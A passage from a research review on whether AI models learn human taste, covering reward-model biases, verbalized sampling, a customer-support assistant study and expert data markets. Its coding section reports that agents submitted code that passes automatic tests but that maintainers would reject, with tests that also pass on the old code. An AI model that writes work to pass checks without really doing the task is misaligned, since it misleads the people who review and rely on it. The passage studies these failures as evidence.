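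Developers can also repair the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs to its training data in which the padded or flattering version is labelled as worse. This cut the model's disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, without lowering scores on a standard test of reward models. The gain is modest, and the method requires developers to know which biases to look for.

Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several responses and the probability of each. They reason that a model asked for one joke will typically give a stock joke, but the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one response at a time. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety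 and raised people's ratings by about a quarter.

So preference training hides much of a model's variety without destroying it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the loss of variety after training, but they tested only turning off the model's written reasoning, which didn't increase variety. They didn't test asking the model for several answers at once.

Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come from asking for a list of answers, and may not depend on the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many valid ones. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 77.6% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. The result may not hold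 for stories, because these questions had answers that can be listed.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, applied the idea to one of the more obvious signs of AI fiction, the overuse of names like Elara and Elias. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models. When they banned the most common names, the models repeated other names, many of them invented. A better method was to have the model write the story with blanks for the names and suggest several sets of names with probabilities. A program then chose among the sets, avoiding names it had used often. This cut the chance that two characters in the collection shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. The method would be harder to apply to tired premises, because nobody has an equally simple way to count them.

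When losses come from the preference signals, developers need different signals. They could hire raters who know the field, or ask how strongly each rater prefers her choice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend revising the measure periodically as some qualities improve and others suffer, and prove that in their model this can produce gains even under pessimistic assumptions. An editor could do this by judging the model's latest stories every few weeks, so that the reward model learns about faults that appeared after her first choices.

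Training a separate reward model for each person or group would keep one group's preferences from overriding another's. In the study of written criteria, separate weights for each Reddit forum made moderators' removals much easier to predict, but separate weights for subfields didn't help on other tasks, so the benefit depends on whether the groups have different standards. Each model also needs enough choices to learn from, and an editor who accepts ten stories a year provides few examples. Even an accurate model of her taste would not prevent the output from narrowing. If she slightly prefers stories about the sea and β is 30, a language model optimised for her taste will write about little else.

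## Evidence from workplaces and products in use

A model's output has practical consequences at work. A customer may remain locked out of her account, and a programmer who accepts bad code may have to repair it later. Success at work therefore means more than winning a blind comparison of short passages. But workplaces rarely change one thing at a time. Managers choose who gets a tool and workers choose which suggestions to follow, so a company may find that its staff do better with a model without knowing whether the model has learned anyone's tacit skill.

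### Customer support

The best technical support agents know when to ask another question before suggesting a solution and how to calm an angry customer, but these skills are hard to turn into rules. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who used typed chat to help American small businesses with a company's software. Between the autumn of 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an AI assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

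The assistant's developers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early language model, on past chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by top performers. They also trained the model, by a method similar to RLHF, to favour replies that showed empathy and cited suitable documents.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how each agent's results changed after they got the assistant, and compared this with the changes among agents who didn't have it. They ranked agents' skill by speed, success rate and customer satisfaction.

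| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | no significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | no effect |

New agents with the assistant were solving about 2.5 problems an hour after two months. Those without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

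Managers decided who got the assistant, and the agents they chose were already somewhat better than the rest. Comparing each agent with her own earlier record corrects for any constant difference in ability, but not for managers choosing agents who were about to improve. A small randomised pilot gave similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they used other agents for comparison. The average gain still seems fairly reliable.

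It is less clear that novices gained because the assistant passed on the best agents' skill. One piece of evidence is that the similarity between high-skill and low-skill agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. This increase is larger than it looks, because a high-skill agent's own messages from before and after the rollout had a similarity of only 0.67. Low-skill agents also changed their writing more than high-skill agents did. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may have changed too. Messages would also become more alike if both groups pasted in the same suggestions, even if nobody learned anything.

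The assistant's occasional outages provide a better test. During these outages, which lasted a few minutes or hours, agents who had used the assistant for about three months still finished chats faster than before they got it, while those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. The agents who improved seem to have learned from the assistant. However, outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether the agents solved the problems.

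Help from a model doesn't always have this effect. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI narrowed the performance gap between more and less educated people, but a gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI. The support agents may have learned more because they practised for months and saw how customers reacted to each reply. Their managers, by contrast, often told them to work faster without explaining how.

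The agents may not have learned from their best colleagues, though. Agents in the Philippines began to write more like native speakers of American English, but they could have picked this up from GPT-3, which could already write polite, idiomatic English. Links to documents would help a novice no matter whose chats the assistant had learned from. The assistant also shortened chats by 15% on the topics an agent met least often and by 10% on those she met most often, after adjusting for how common each topic was overall. This could happen if the assistant pooled many agents' experience, but also if it just found the right document quickly. The company could have separated these explanations by giving some agents an assistant trained on the best agents' chats and others one trained on average agents' chats.

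The best agents' success rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Yet they followed the suggestions about as often as other agents did, and more often over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted them, or that they accepted an adequate reply to save the effort of writing a better one. The developers kept training the assistant on top agents' chats, so it could end up learning from its own suggestions. The assistant showed no sign of decline during the study, since agents given later versions gained about as much in their first month as those given earlier ones.

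### Code that passes its tests

Programmers who want to change an open-source project submit a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Automatic tests can check that the code works, but a maintainer also considers whether other people can read it and change it safely, which is partly a matter of taste.

In 2025, METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large projects. The code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of the results, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed the tests, whereas the original programmers had averaged 1.3 hours to do a task from scratch. So the agent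 had done much of the work, but the estimates are rough, the sample was very small, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a stronger test based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the software projects in the set reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without being told who or what had written them. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those.

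METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed ordinary faults as well as poor taste. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker in this respect than Anthropic's models. These differences suggest that models can learn what maintainers want, though not always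 at the same rate as they learn to pass tests.

The maintainers rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had accepted, so their judgements are also noisy, or their standards had changed. With 47 human solutions, the 68% acceptance rate could easily be off by 13 points either way, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, and the models had one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their code after a review. METR thinks better instructions or feedback could fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

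Newer models may do better. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, worked with more than 20 open-source maintainers on a test of whether code is fit to merge. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable models struggled when the test launched. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the current version marks each solution against a weighted list of criteria and gives it zero if it fails any essential one. The test therefore measures how well a model meets standards that maintainers managed to write down. Repeating METR's blind reviews with late-2026 models would also show how often maintainers reject code for reasons not on such a list.

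Maintainers' everyday decisions are far more plentiful but an unreliable guide to quality. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to the files that set up servers and other computing resources. Within the same projects, maintainers merged fewer changes when the programmer disclosed that an agent had written them, but undisclosed agent work showed no such difference. Maintainers may have reacted to the disclosure itself, or programmers who disclosed using an agent may have supervised it less closely.

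Merged code can also turn out to be bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high as for human changes in the same projects. At the time of merging, little distinguished the changes that would need fixing from the rest. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had made to speed up programs. Nine brought no significant speedup or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with a change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change worked.

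A model trained to predict merges would therefore partly learn what gets past a busy maintainer. Later repairs are a better signal because they depend on how the code performed, but they leave out faults that nobody has noticed.

### Buying experts' judgement

The support company got its training data as a by-product of ordinary work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether employers should pay workers for it. Some AI developers already pay experts to produce such data. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* describes several companies in this market:

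- Surge, which supplies training data to leading AI laboratories, has poets and other published writers compare pairs of texts and comment on them.
- Contra Labs connects AI developers with designers, writers and video editors. Its chief executive, Ben Huffman, says those at the top of their fields can earn about $50 to $250 an hour.
- Taste Labs has raised $18.5 million to collect experts' annotations and evaluations, starting with design.
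- Figma, which makes design software, trains models on examples that its own designers have picked as "good" or "great".

These accounts come mostly from the companies themselves, and Fast Company cites no independent test of whether the experts' feedback improved any model's taste. The nearest evidence is the small academic study of professional writers' edits.

Expert choices are also expensive. If poets earning $50 to $250 an hour each judged ten pairs of stories an hour, collecting as many pairs as LitBench used to train its reward models would cost roughly $220,000 to $1.1 million. A large laboratory could afford that, but it would have to believe that models learn something from poets' choices that they don't learn from the free Reddit votes LitBench used.

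Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, thinks many developers wrongly believe that rubrics and popular benchmarks can make a model smart enough to reason its way to good taste. The study of written criteria partly supports his view, at least for fiction, but he has a commercial reason to say so. More surprisingly, his colleague Nick Heiner admits that the result depends on the taste of the people who manage the data as well as that of the experts. These managers decide whom to hire, what to ask and whose answers to count more heavily. A model trained on "expert taste" may therefore have learned the taste of one company's chosen experts. A laboratory could measure this by training two copies of a model, each on choices collected by a different company, and checking how much their outputs differ.

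Practitioners disagree about how long people will keep an advantage over AI in taste. Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, quotes the investor Paul Graham, who expects taste to matter more once anyone can make anything. *Taste Is Not a Moat*, a blog post by a software engineer, argues that a person's taste is valuable only where it is better than a model's default, and that the default improves every few months.

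### Learning one user's taste

A personal product can learn one user's likings, such as the editor's fondness for sea stories. It might ask her to rate a set of images or texts and use the ratings to build a profile. In the simplest version,

her score = general score + personal adjustment

The general score comes from many people's choices, so the profile only has to capture how she differs from them. That takes far fewer ratings than learning her taste from scratch. The product can then use the profile to choose among outputs, or give it to the model as an extra input.

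Users can also adapt a model themselves. Krea, which makes image and video generators, has released a model that anyone can download and retrain to suit their taste. *Taste Is Not a Moat* describes a method that needs no retraining. A language model shows the user two versions of a headline or a page layout and asks which they prefer and why. After 10 to 15 rounds, it writes a one-page summary of the user's taste to include in later prompts.

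The summary can hold only what the user or the model could put into words. The suggested prompt also has the model criticise both versions before the user chooses. This may change her preference, as analysing the jams changed the students' preferences.

The post's author also writes drafts alongside a model and notes where the model's version makes him wince, even if he can't yet say why. This is a more promising way to find tacit standards because it starts from a reaction to a particular sentence. But he then turns each reaction into a written rule, which may leave out what made the sentence wrong there but acceptable elsewhere.

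There is little independent evidence of how well any of these methods work. User satisfaction alone wouldn't show that they work, because someone who has spent an hour rating images may see her own taste in whatever images the system produces. A fairer test would show her some images made with her profile and some made with a stranger's, without telling her which were which.

Her own inconsistency also limits how well any profile can predict her choices. Suppose she sees the same pairs of images a month later and makes the same choice 80% of the time. If she is equally inconsistent on every pair, even a perfect profile would predict only about 89% of her choices, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. If the general score already predicts 72% and the profile predicts 75%, the profile has added only 3 of the 17 percentage points available, so it has captured little of her personal taste.

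### When people start to write like models

All these methods assume that people's taste stays the same while a model learns it. But people who use models every day read a lot of model-written text, which may change how they write or judge.

Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *But where does taste come from?*, quotes a blogger whose readers complained that one of his posts sounded as if a language model had written it. He reread it and was appalled to find that he agreed. He said he had spent a year reading models' output and working beside them until their "cadence" was part of his "mental archive". Lemmer-Webber thinks regular users stop noticing the faults of model-written text, as people stop noticing a smell, and that they can develop taste only by doing the work themselves.

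This is one man's account of his own writing, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. He may also have used a model more than he remembered. The support agents provide more systematic evidence that a model can change how people write at work, but their messages included text copied from the assistant. Researchers could get closer to the agents' own habits by looking only at messages for which the assistant had offered no suggestion. The assistant made no suggestions in 30 to 40% of chats, even when it was working normally.

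People's writing can also change without their tastes changing. The blogger disliked his post as soon as he read it as a reader would. Exposure may even turn people against a model's habits. Ben Blumenrose, a designer and investor interviewed by Fast Company, recognises AI-made websites by their colour gradients and floating dashboards, and expects designers to respond with stranger, more personal work. Raters like him would push a model away from its current style, while raters who had grown used to that style would reinforce it. Developers would find the reinforcement harder to notice, because raters would increasingly favour the model's output and the model would seem to be improving.

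Developers could check for this by keeping comparisons that people made before they used language models much, and asking the same people to judge the same pairs again every year. Some answers would change through noise or because tastes change anyway, so the developers would also need a control group of people who had hardly used a model in the meantime. Such people are becoming harder to find.
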